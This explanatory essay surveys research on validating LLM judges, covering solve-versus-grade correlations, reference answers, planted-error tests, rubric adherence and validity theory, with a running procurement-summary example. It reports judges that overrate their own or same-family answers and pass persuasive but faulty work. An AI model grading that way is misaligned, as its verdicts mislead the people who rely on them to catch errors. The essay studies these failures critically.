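For each question $i$, the researchers recorded three things, each as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- $G_i$: the judge answers the question correctly when asked it directly.
- $J_i$: the judge grades the other model's answer correctly.
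- $A_i$: the other model's answer is correct.

Models appear to grade answers much better when they can solve the question themselves. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 0.89 as a judge on questions it could answer and 0.33 on questions it could not. All 11 judges scored higher on the questions they could answer.

But a judge that did no checking could produce the same gap. Suppose the weaker models correctly answer 80% of the questions the judge can solve and only 20% of those it can't, because easy questions tend to be easy for every model. A judge that passes every answer would then have an F1 of 0.89 on the first group and 0.33 on the second. These percentages are invented, but on MMLU Pro every judge did pass more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

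The raw correlation between $G$ and $J$ has the same problem, because both are related to $A$. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of $A$ from both:

$$r_{G,J|A} = \frac{r_{G,J} - r_{G,A}\, r_{J,A}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{G,A}^2)(1 - r_{J,A}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{G,J}$ is the ordinary correlation between solving and grading, and the other two terms are the correlations of each with $A$, the correctness of the graded answer. A result of zero means no linear relationship between solving and grading remains once $A$ is held fixed.

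Suppose a judge can solve half of 200 questions. As before, 80% of the answers in that half are right, and 20% in the other half. The judge grades 95% of right answers correctly but only 40% of wrong ones, whether or not it can solve the question. It will still grade 84% of answers correctly in the half it can solve and 51% in the other half. The raw correlation between solving and grading correctly is 0.35. Their correlations with $A$ are 0.60 and 0.59, and the product of these is also 0.35. The partial correlation is therefore zero, which is correct because solving made no difference to this judge's grading.

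The main results cover 11 judges on three datasets, or 33 combinations. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of them and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. The researchers conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

The numbers don't fully support this conclusion. A judge that tends to pass answers will grade right ones correctly whether or not it can solve the question, so being able to solve it can only help with wrong answers. Suppose the judge in the example catches 60% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 30% of wrong answers to questions it can't. It is twice as likely to catch an error when it can solve the question, yet the partial correlation is only 0.16. Ten of the 11 judges had a higher partial correlation on MMLU Pro. A weak partial correlation can therefore accompany a difference that matters a great deal to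 the judge's users.

On most of the datasets, models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges. *JudgeBench* had earlier reported a strong correlation between solving and judging ability. A model's score on the task therefore helps somewhat in choosing between candidate judges, but it is a poorer guide to which of the chosen judge's verdicts are right.

### Giving the judge its own answer

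The ordinary prompt in these experiments already told the judge to solve the question before grading. Lin and colleagues then added the judge's own earlier answer to the prompt as a reference. The average partial correlation rose by about 0.35, and the correlation exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations.

Judges became much better at catching wrong answers to questions they could solve. Their F1 scores on these answers rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97 on MMLU Pro. But they became worse at grading answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Overall, the method helped on MMLU Pro when a judge's own accuracy was above 50%, though the researchers expect this threshold to differ elsewhere.

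The higher correlation is partly a product of the method. The more a judge relies on its own answer, the more its verdict depends on whether that answer is right. This makes the judge's exam score a better predictor of how accurately it grades, without necessarily making the grading more accurate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studies LLM judges that mark an answer correct when it matches their own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. This effect was largest for models from the judge's own company or family. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A team using an older model to judge whether a new one beats its predecessors would therefore get a biased result.

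### Mathematics, before and after reasoning models

Mathematics is a convenient test because the final answers are known. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave open models two worked solutions to the same problem and asked whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was right. Llama 3.1 70B's judgments were less accurate on problems that were harder to solve, falling from 90% on primary-school word problems to 74% on multiple-choice quantitative problems and 61% on competition problems.

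The best four judges recognised more than 95% of the cases where both solutions were right. They did worst when both were wrong, which fits Lin and colleagues' later finding that judges tend to accept answers as correct.

When exactly one solution was right, the judges favoured the one from the generally stronger model, and their accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model had the right answer. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. They predicted 70% to 75% of verdicts from stylistic features such as sequences of parts of speech, and they infer that the judges largely ignored the reasoning.

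Other explanations are possible. If correct solutions tend to share a style, style will predict a judge's verdicts even if the judge follows the mathematics. When a strong model fails a problem that a weak one solves, strong models probably make the same mistake on it, so the judge may have made it too.

These judges are now old, but later work lends some support to the suspicion about persuasive writing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that merely showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer could mislead it. The effect was similar whether or not the model was judging its own answer.

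No published study appears to have repeated the partial-correlation analysis with reasoning models. The closest is *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), in which reasoning models graded solutions from 0 to 3. They handled the easy cases well, giving full marks to more than 90% of sound solutions with the right answer and to fewer than 3% of faulty solutions with a wrong one.

Judges found it much harder to catch solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of them. Newer models did better, but GPT-5 still gave full marks to 48.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1% and Claude Fable 5 to 16.6%. The judges may often have worked out the answer themselves and then paid less attention to how the solution got there. If so, being able to solve a problem helps a judge catch wrong answers but not bad arguments for right ones.

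Strong models also have trouble grading people's work. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), no judge matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38% of real students' solutions. Exact agreement is a harsh measure, but the judges also deviated from the agreed marks by much more than human graders did. The better ones, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro, were typically off by about 1.6 to 1.7 points. Deciding how many points a partly correct argument deserves is a different skill from solving the problem, and Gemini 3 Pro's own mathematical ability is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

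### What a correct reference does

The clearest evidence that a model's ability to solve a question affects how well it grades answers comes from finance. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full reference answers. Each took about an hour to create and verify. A typical question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under a particular reporting standard. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers three times. The same financial professionals marked the answers to the finance questions.

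Five of the six models also served as judges. In one task, the judge saw two answers, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. This design avoids the problem that Lin and colleagues had to correct for, because a judge gains no advantage by passing every answer. The table gives kappa with the human verdicts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Could the judge answer? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
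|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it could not answer. A human-written reference raised Llama's kappa on the questions it had failed from 0.39 to 0.92 for the same answers, so the drop can't be due only to harder questions producing answers that are harder to compare.

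Some of the gap may be due to self-preference, the tendency of a model to overrate its own work. The judges had also written some of the answers, so when GPT-4o compared two answers to a question it had failed, one could be its own wrong answer. When the judges graded answers one at a time, they marked wrong answers as correct more often if they had written them. This difference was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own, and a human-written reference reduced it.

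Agreement was lower when the judges graded answers one at a time. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. A human-written reference raised these to 0.59 and 0.81. The 0.81 has a wide margin of error, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4o grades better when it doesn't know the answer. The annotators saw the same references while grading, which probably increased their agreement with the judges.

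A good reference improved grading more than a bigger model did. With the human references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached about 0.55 on single answers, better than GPT-4o without them.

The benefit of giving a judge a reference answer depends on that answer being correct. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across the judges was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. A reference from a different question gave 0.50, which is no worse than having none, but a reference edited to contain a mistake cut kappa to 0.21.

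Such mistakes are common. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had generated for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

A judge may also ignore a correct reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that conflicted with what the models had learned in training, and the judges often failed to follow them. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges reach correct grades by overruling references that were wrong. But if a procurement rule has changed since the model was trained, the lawyer's reference is right, and a judge that relies on its training instead will mark correct summaries wrong.

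*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. On questions with one right answer, giving the judge a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, while giving it the background knowledge instead raised it to 0.852. The reference helped more partly because a correct answer repeats it and is therefore easy to recognise.

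On summaries, the reference appeared to make the judge flag more correct sentences as wrong. This result is tentative because the increase could have been due to chance under one of the two scoring methods. The study concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. For tender notices, a list of the facts that every summary must get right, such as the deadline and the turnover rule, would be closer to a single acceptable answer than a lawyer's finished summary.

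### Good totals from imperfect marks

The best evidence that a model doesn't need to be able to solve a question to grade answers to it comes from university exams. In *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) gave seven models ten computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, with 154 questions in all, and the university's lecturers marked the answers. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, earned 59.4% of the points and GPT-4V earned 58.2%, while students averaged 45.3%. Yet when GPT-4V graded the exams, its totals correlated with the lecturers' totals at up to 0.948.

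That figure is the highest from 14 prompt variants, but GPT-4V's lowest was 0.886. With no worked examples in the prompt, its correlation was 0.911 without a reference answer and 0.938 with one. A model that lost over 40% of the points as a candidate could rank other candidates in nearly the right order.

The correlations were much lower on single questions. For text-only questions, they were 0.61 and 0.70 in the same two conditions, and the best variant reached 0.73. The reference made a clear difference here, though it had hardly changed the totals.

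Totals correlate better because random errors partly cancel when they are added up, while real differences between candidates accumulate. Suppose the judge's mark for each question is the expert's mark plus an independent random error. Let $r$ be the correlation on single questions, $k$ the number of questions, and $\rho$ the correlation between the expert's marks for the same candidate on different questions. If all questions count equally and vary equally, the correlation between the totals is

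$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1/r^2 - 1}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}}$$

A SciEx exam has about 15 questions. With $r = 0.7$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, $R$ is 0.94, close to what Dinh and colleagues found. If candidates who did well on one question did no better than others on the next, $\rho$ would be zero and exam totals would correlate no better than grades on a single question. The seven models' scores ranged from 21.5% to 59.4%, a wide spread, and models of nearly equal ability would be harder to rank.

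Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. When GPT-4V graded without a reference, it always ranked itself above Claude 3 Opus, whereas the lecturers ranked Claude slightly higher. GPT-4V's marks also agreed least with the lecturers' marks on Claude's answers.

*CUS-QA* (2025), a set of open-ended questions that require local knowledge, shows the same contrast with a different judge. Llama 3.3 70B's scores for whole systems correlated above 0.95 with human scores in most conditions on text questions, but its agreement on single answers was lower. The judge also tended to misgrade the same questions whichever model had answered them. These errors can leave a ranking almost unchanged because they affect every model, but they still mislead anyone who relies on the grade for one of those questions.

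Stephan and colleagues found that their judges could reliably tell which of two models was better on average, but using them to choose the better answer to each problem did not reliably improve results. It was more sensible to have the judge solve the problem itself and take a majority vote of its answer and the two models' answers. The procurement office faces the harder task, since it needs to know whether a particular summary is safe to publish.

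### What the solving check is worth

A judge that fails a task itself is a poor choice for grading single outputs without a reference. GPT-4o's kappa on pairs was 0.30 for questions it had failed, and it did worse when given its own answer. Passing the task is less informative about a judge's grading than failing it. On single answers to questions GPT-4o could solve, its kappa was still only 0.46, and much newer models accept faulty arguments that end in the right result.

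Checking whether the judge can answer the questions itself is much less useful when it has a correct reference. Given one, Llama 3.3 70B judged pairs equally well whether or not it could answer the question. It makes more sense to test whether the judge accurately compares outputs with references, including some references that contradict the answer it would have given. However, a reference does not show how serious an error is. Karp and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave the failed Polish judgments high marks even though it had been given the correct findings.

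The check needs questions with known right answers, and a team that has the right answer to a question can put it in the judge's prompt. The check is therefore mainly useful for estimating how well the judge will do on future outputs that nobody has written a reference for. For example, the procurement office could ask the judge to extract the bidding conditions from 50 past notices and have a lawyer correct the results. The share the judge gets right estimates its accuracy on similar future notices, and the office can use the corrected lists as references whenever it compares summaries of those 50.

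## Tests with planted errors

A planted-error test checks a judge's verdicts directly, whereas sub-skill checks measure what it can do outside of judging. Researchers take an output they know to be good, add a mistake, and see whether the verdict gets worse. They pair this with a no-effect test, in which they make a change that shouldn't matter, such as a rewording, and check that the verdict stays the same.

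Changing one thing at a time lets you tell what caused a verdict. Summary B of the tender notice gets the turnover rule wrong, but it also reads better than Summary A. If a judge prefers A, it may have detected the error, or it may just favour plainer prose.

### Two edits and four results

Suppose a procurement lawyer has confirmed that Summary A is correct, and the judge has passed it. The summary says that bidders need a turnover of at least €2 million "in each of the last three years". To plant an error, someone changes "in each of" to "over". The sentence still reads well, but a firm with a turnover of €700,000 a year now seems to qualify. For the no-effect test, someone moves the deadline from the start of the summary to the end.

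| Verdict after the reordering | Verdict after the planted error | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The judge responds to the error and not to the wording |
| Pass | Pass | The judge is steady but misses the error |
| Fail | Fail | The judge may react to any change, so the second "fail" is weak evidence that it found the error |
| Fail | Pass | The judge is wrong both times |

A single pair can come out right by luck, so researchers use many texts and report two rates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define them as

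$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(T_{\text{no effect}}(x))] \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(T_{\text{error}}(x))]$$

where $J(x)$ is the verdict on text $x$ and $T(x)$ is the edited text. A judge that passes everything has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. One that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Both would score 0.5 if someone averaged the two rates, although neither judge is any use. Chen and colleagues predict that the usual cures for an unreliable judge, such as taking a majority vote over several runs, will raise $S$ without raising $R$, but they haven't tested this.

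The formula for $R$ counts any changed verdict, including one that moves the wrong way, which can matter a lot with a weak judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the MT-Bench paper of nearly the same name, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged 493 pairs of responses. Another model had written one response in each pair to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. The verdict changed in 55.6% of the pairs. The judge passed the good response and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of all pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%.

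There are several ways to plant an error. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple code that alters numbers, deletes names or cuts off the last sentences, and the same code works in many languages. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write the errors, and people reviewed a quarter of them in each category. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes the source instead of the answer. For example, if a summary correctly gives a deadline of 14 May, changing the date in the source to 21 May makes the summary wrong. Because the summary itself isn't edited, the judge can't detect the error from clumsy editing.

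### Claims that go further than the evidence

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They planted two kinds of overclaim. Scope edits make a claim cover more cases, while strength edits make it firmer without changing the cases it covers. If a sentence reports that a method may improve performance in one basin, a scope edit could change "one basin" to "all basins", and a strength edit could delete "may".

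One model family wrote the edits, and a second checked that each edit changed only the intended feature and left the facts intact. Three people then compared each original sentence with its edited version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either one claimed more than the evidence supported. An edit was included in the test only if a majority agreed that it had the intended effect. Of the 288 planted overclaims, 246 met this standard.

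The supposedly harmless edits did worse, with only 96 of 190 surviving. Most of the losses came from two types of edit that lengthened a sentence. The model writing the padding had added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. Even after the researchers filtered these out, the annotators disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. The researchers dropped both types, so the study can't show whether its judges' verdicts stay the same when a text merely gets longer.

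Seven models from a third set of families then graded the sentences: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-4.7 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Nemotron 3 Nano. To turn grades into verdicts, the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that left at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged by the no-effect edits. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over the seven judges.

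| Edit | Kind | Pairs | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Turn one observation into a standing fact | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Delete the conditions of the observation | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
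| Delete a hedge ("may") | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No effect | 22 | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | No effect | 54 | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No effect | 20 | 2.9% |

Overall, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. The high $S$ is partly due to the cut-off the researchers chose. With a looser one, the judges would have caught more errors but also had more false reactions. The finding is that the judges caught few overclaims at a level of steadiness most users would want.

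$R$ ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku gave a sentence the same grade on a second attempt only 41% of the time, even at temperature zero, so some of its changed verdicts may be noise. But its verdict changed after only 8.3% of the no-effect edits, which suggests that noise explains only a small part of its $R$.

All seven judges caught scope edits more often than strength edits, on average 38.3% against 26.2%, though the gap for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.3 percentage points. Results for individual edits are a better guide than these averages, because the judges noticed deleted conditions more often than widened populations. A procurement office should worry most about deleted hedges. If a notice says that the city "may" extend a contract and the summary says that it will, a bidder could price the job on income it never receives.

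These rates probably understate what the judges detected. A judge may detect that a claim has grown stronger but return the same verdict because the change doesn't move the grade past the cut-off. The judges are also small or inexpensive models, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would perform. Chen and colleagues write that they covered four domains, but they don't name them or report results for each, so the results are evidence about scientific claims in general.

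### Whether the judges named the right change

The judges only graded sentences and did not have to identify the edit, although the study's title suggests they did. The closest evidence comes from the model that checked the edits. It also checked whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original, and it detected 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits. It identified the right kind for 82% of the edits it detected. No person had confirmed these edits, so some of the misses may have been edits that changed nothing.

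An earlier version of the procedure let this model decide which edits counted as errors. The model rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. Each time, it described the change in its notes but judged that it didn't matter, much as GPT-4o did with the wrong article in the Polish judgment. If the researchers had kept this filter, they would have tested the judges only on errors that a model could already recognize, and $R$ would have looked much better.

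A stricter scoring rule can distinguish a judge that noticed the planted error from one that failed the text for another reason. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), an AI agent wrote code from a guide in which the researchers had planted a defect. The agent got credit for detecting the defect only if its log named the affected relation and proposed a correction. The procurement office could likewise count a "fail" as a detection only when the judge's explanation mentions the turnover rule.

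### Why ordinary validation can miss this

A judge can agree well with human labels and still have a low $R$ if surface features alone can predict the labels. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. One classifier predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would get 50%. On three other public label sets, such classifiers had accuracies between 54.7% and 62.4%.

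Part of a judge's agreement with the human votes could therefore come from features that have nothing to do with accuracy, though the votes aren't necessarily wrong, since people may really prefer longer answers. *RewardBench*, one of the other label sets, was designed to prevent a bias towards length by favouring pairs in which the preferred answer was no longer than the rejected one. This introduced the opposite bias, and always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

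Chen and colleagues also claim in their abstract that asking a model for accuracy makes its claims narrower but stronger. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that they did not run that experiment.

### Obviously wrong answers

*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) reports how judges scored plainly wrong answers, which should be easier to catch than overclaims, which are subtle. The task imitates a classroom. "Teacher" systems write questions about a text, "Student" systems answer them from that text alone, and "Evaluator" systems mark the answers from 0 to 100. The texts came from seven sources, including fact-checks of Czech politicians, a Ukrainian biology textbook and a university lecture, and all systems used English versions.

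Two teams entered valid Evaluators, built on Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 7B, and the organisers added one using GPT-4.1-nano. The organisers then damaged the items by shuffling the words of an answer or pairing it with a text on a different kind of subject. In one of two other tests, they used an answer to a different question, and in the other they scrambled or replaced the question. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which results belong to which of these two tests, so the table gives both averages together.

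| Evaluator | Undamaged items | Shuffled answer or wrong text | Mismatched answer; damaged question (order unclear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9 | 32.9 | 59.4 and 67.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 55.4 | 57.7 and 58.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65.5 | 13.3 | 26.4 and 49.4 |

The marks for the damaged items should have been close to zero, but Mistral's hardly dropped. Their spread is almost exactly what a judge would produce by giving only 0 or 100, so Mistral in effect accepted about 55% of the answers that were shuffled or came with the wrong text, compared with about 62% of the undamaged ones.

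In one item, the text described a political party's election committee, but the question asked how genetically modified bacteria produce insulin. A Student system ignored the text and explained insulin production from general knowledge. Gemma gave this answer 95 out of 100, although the task allowed only answers based on the text. Šindelář and Bojar suspect that Evaluators mistake an answer on the same topic as the question for a correct one.

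Some high marks for damaged questions were fair. For example, Gemma gave 100 to a Student's reply that the text contained no information about insulin. The undamaged items are also an imperfect comparison, because many of the Students' answers to them were poor. On answers written by experts, Gemma averaged 94.7, GPT-4.1-nano 80.9 and Mistral 72.7.

The organisers found that judges asked for a mark between 0 and 100 often used only the two ends of the scale, so they gave GPT-4.1-nano six levels, each described in words. It was the most responsive of the three judges to damage, but the judges also used different models and prompts, so the scale may not be the reason. All three are small models from 2025 or earlier, and there was no matching test using changes that should have no effect. The results show that a judge can give sensible-looking marks to ordinary answers and still fail at a very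 basic level, but they are poor evidence of how often current judges do so.

### Whether the verdict follows from the criteria

Many rubrics ask for a score on each criterion and then an overall verdict. If the judge follows the rubric, the verdict should depend on those scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which an LLM judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. The judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

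Their measure of *schematic adherence* is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain. For judgment $i$, with overall score $o_i$ and criterion scores $f_{i1}$ to $f_{i5}$, they fit

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where each $\beta_j$ is the weight that the judge appears to give a criterion and $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains unexplained. They also fit a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores, and report the better $R^2$ of the two. (This $R^2$ is a standard measure of fit and has nothing to do with the $R$ above.) A judge that always took the same weighted average of its own scores would get 1.

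GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores accounted for 74% of the variation in its verdicts, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For QwQ-32B, the share was 48% with reasoning and about 40% without. For the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 29% with reasoning and 10% to 13% without.

Part of that may be due to the prompt, which had the judges decide how much each criterion should count for each task. A judge that weighted correctness heavily for a medical question and style heavily for a poem would be following instructions, but a single set of weights for all 500 requests would fit it badly. Unreadable verdicts are another possible cause. The researchers recorded them as "no preference", and DeepSeek, when run without reasoning, produced them for 13% to 17% of its criterion scores.

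*Psychometric validity*, the other measure, asks whether the criteria give consistent and distinct signals. For each criterion $i$,

$$V_i = (1 - \phi_i)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,D_i\right)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is based on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of items (in this case the 500 requests) measures the same thing. $D_i$ is how distinguishable the criterion is from the others, and $\phi_i$ is the share of missing or unusable scores. The researchers rescale $\alpha_i$ and $D_i$ to run from 0 to 1, then average $V_i$ over the criteria. A criterion that is perfectly consistent but indistinguishable from the rest gets only 0.5.

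Correctness, completeness and style were highly consistent but only moderately distinct. Safety did worst, mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety score a third of the time. Conciseness scored well but had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges couldn't distinguish between the criteria.

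That conclusion needs more support. One set of models in the study ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model, to GPT-4. GPT-4's answers are more correct, more complete and better written, so even a perfect judge's scores for these qualities would be highly correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes the same point about essay marking. It tries to remove the effect of real differences in quality before looking for a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every separate score. The 12 LLM judges showed more of this effect than the most careful human raters, but about as much as the other human raters. The estimates depended heavily on the statistical set-up, even for the same human raters.

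Planted errors are a more direct test. If someone changes a correct date to a wrong one in a concise, well-written answer, the score for correctness should fall and the scores for conciseness and style should not. Neither study did this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores each criterion in a separate query, which is a common precaution against halo effects. When Feuer and colleagues tried separate queries, the scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

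Rankings can hide these problems. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, and the criteria then explain 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that this conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. Averaging over 500 requests would have a similar effect, as it did with the exam totals in *SciEx*. A ranking that looks consistent is therefore not evidence that the individual verdicts follow the rubric.

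### Planted errors and real ones

Planted-error tests take little expert time. Testers can plant a dozen different errors in one good summary, and the expert only has to confirm that each edit introduces the intended error. But in actual use the judge will have to catch the errors that models make, which may be harder to spot than planted ones.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of planted and natural errors. The system it tests turns questions into database queries and withholds some answers based on a score, which combines fixed rules with an LLM judge's checks for particular faults. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. For the kinds that depended on the judge, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the damaged answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that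 the model had produced on its own.

Even 43.7% overstates how well the system performed, because it also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls. Much of the difference is probably because the planted errors came from the checklist the system was built to apply, while real errors may not be on any checklist.

Obvious errors also inflate the results. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model checking documents found 9 of 12 absurd insertions, such as a "dolphin choir", but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning the researchers had reversed. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but the difference is in the expected direction.

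Planted errors can resemble real ones if the task is narrow enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 faulty multiplications by a model and generated 10,000 artificial errors for each. Nearly all the model's own mistakes appeared among the artificial ones. Multiplication can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but a summary of a legal notice can contain errors that nobody thought to plant. The procurement office could make its test more realistic by planting mistakes that its lawyers have corrected in past summaries.

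The proportion of errors also differs. Half the items in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, contain a planted error, but few calculations that reach a clinic are wrong. If a judge catches a share $d$ of errors and raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of correct items, and a share $p$ of all items are wrong, then the share of its alarms that point to a real error is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

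If a judge catches 99% of errors ($d = 0.99$) and flags 10% of correct items ($f = 0.10$), 91% of its alarms are real when half the items are wrong, but only 9% are real when 1% of the items are wrong. At that lower error rate, at most 9% of the alarms would be real for seven of the models in *MedPhysBench*. A lawyer who had to check ten false alarms for every real error might soon stop reading the alarms.

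## What has to stay the same for a validation result to carry over

Every agreement figure and detection rate so far describes how a judge performed on particular texts. Applying one to other texts requires a further argument, and people who design tests for humans have spent decades working out what that argument must include.

### Validity belongs to a use

Early theorists treated validity as a property of the test. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes a 1937 definition of validity as the correlation between a test's scores and some other objective measure of the same thing. On that view, a judge that agrees with people about chatbot answers is valid, and the procurement office can simply adopt it.

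The psychologist Samuel Messick did much to replace this view. He held that researchers validate a particular interpretation and use of test scores. A reading test may be good evidence that a pupil can follow a textbook but poor evidence that an applicant will make a good nurse. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) calls validity a matter of degree and says new findings can strengthen or contradict the case for it.

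Michael Kane turned the idea into a procedure in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). The tester writes down every inference between the raw scores and the intended use, then asks how plausible each one is. If the procurement office relied on the MT-Bench result, its argument would look like this.

- The judge agreed with people on one sample of chatbot answers, so it will agree with them on other chatbot answers. This is reasonable if the new answers resemble the old ones.
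- People prefer correct answers, so a judge that shares their preferences recognises correctness. GPT-4o's near-chance score on *JudgeBench* counts against this.
- A judge that recognises correct chatbot answers will also recognise correct summaries of legal notices. Nobody has tested this for the city's judge.
- A summary that the judge passes is safe for bidders to rely on. This depends on which errors get through and what they cost, and agreement rates don't measure either.

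If the office only wanted to know which of two systems writes better summaries on average, its argument could leave out the last inference, and a judge with many random errors might still be good enough.

### Agreement is one kind of evidence

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to LLM judges. It uses "construct" for whatever a measurement is supposed to capture, such as the fluency or correctness of a text, and adopts an existing list of seven kinds of evidence that a measurement captures its construct.

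One paper argues that early studies validated judges mainly by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. This is convergent validity, meaning agreement with another measure of the same construct. The result carries over to a new task only if the human scores measured the right construct and the new task involves the same one.

Other kinds of evidence bear more directly on transfer. A measurement has content validity if it covers every relevant aspect of the construct. A prompt about clarity and completeness may cover most of what matters in a chatbot answer, but for a tender summary it omits legal accuracy. A measurement has discriminant validity if its scores don't also reflect other constructs. If a judge partly rewards length, its verdicts will look fine where longer answers happen to be better, but it will make errors where they aren't. A measurement has predictive validity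 if its scores predict something else that should depend on the construct, such as how many bidders misread the requirements.

Studies that use the same dataset may still measure different constructs. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges on the fluency scores in SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters had compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. One of the three papers gave the judge the original definition of fluency with some irrelevant wording added, another used its own definition, and the third gave none. The scales included 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and some judges chose between two summaries instead of scoring them. All three papers could report agreement with human ratings of fluency, but they measured different things.

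Agreement can also be high on a public benchmark but not elsewhere if the model saw the benchmark during training and partly remembers the right answers. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers have found such memorisation in leading models but haven't established how much it inflates their results as judges.

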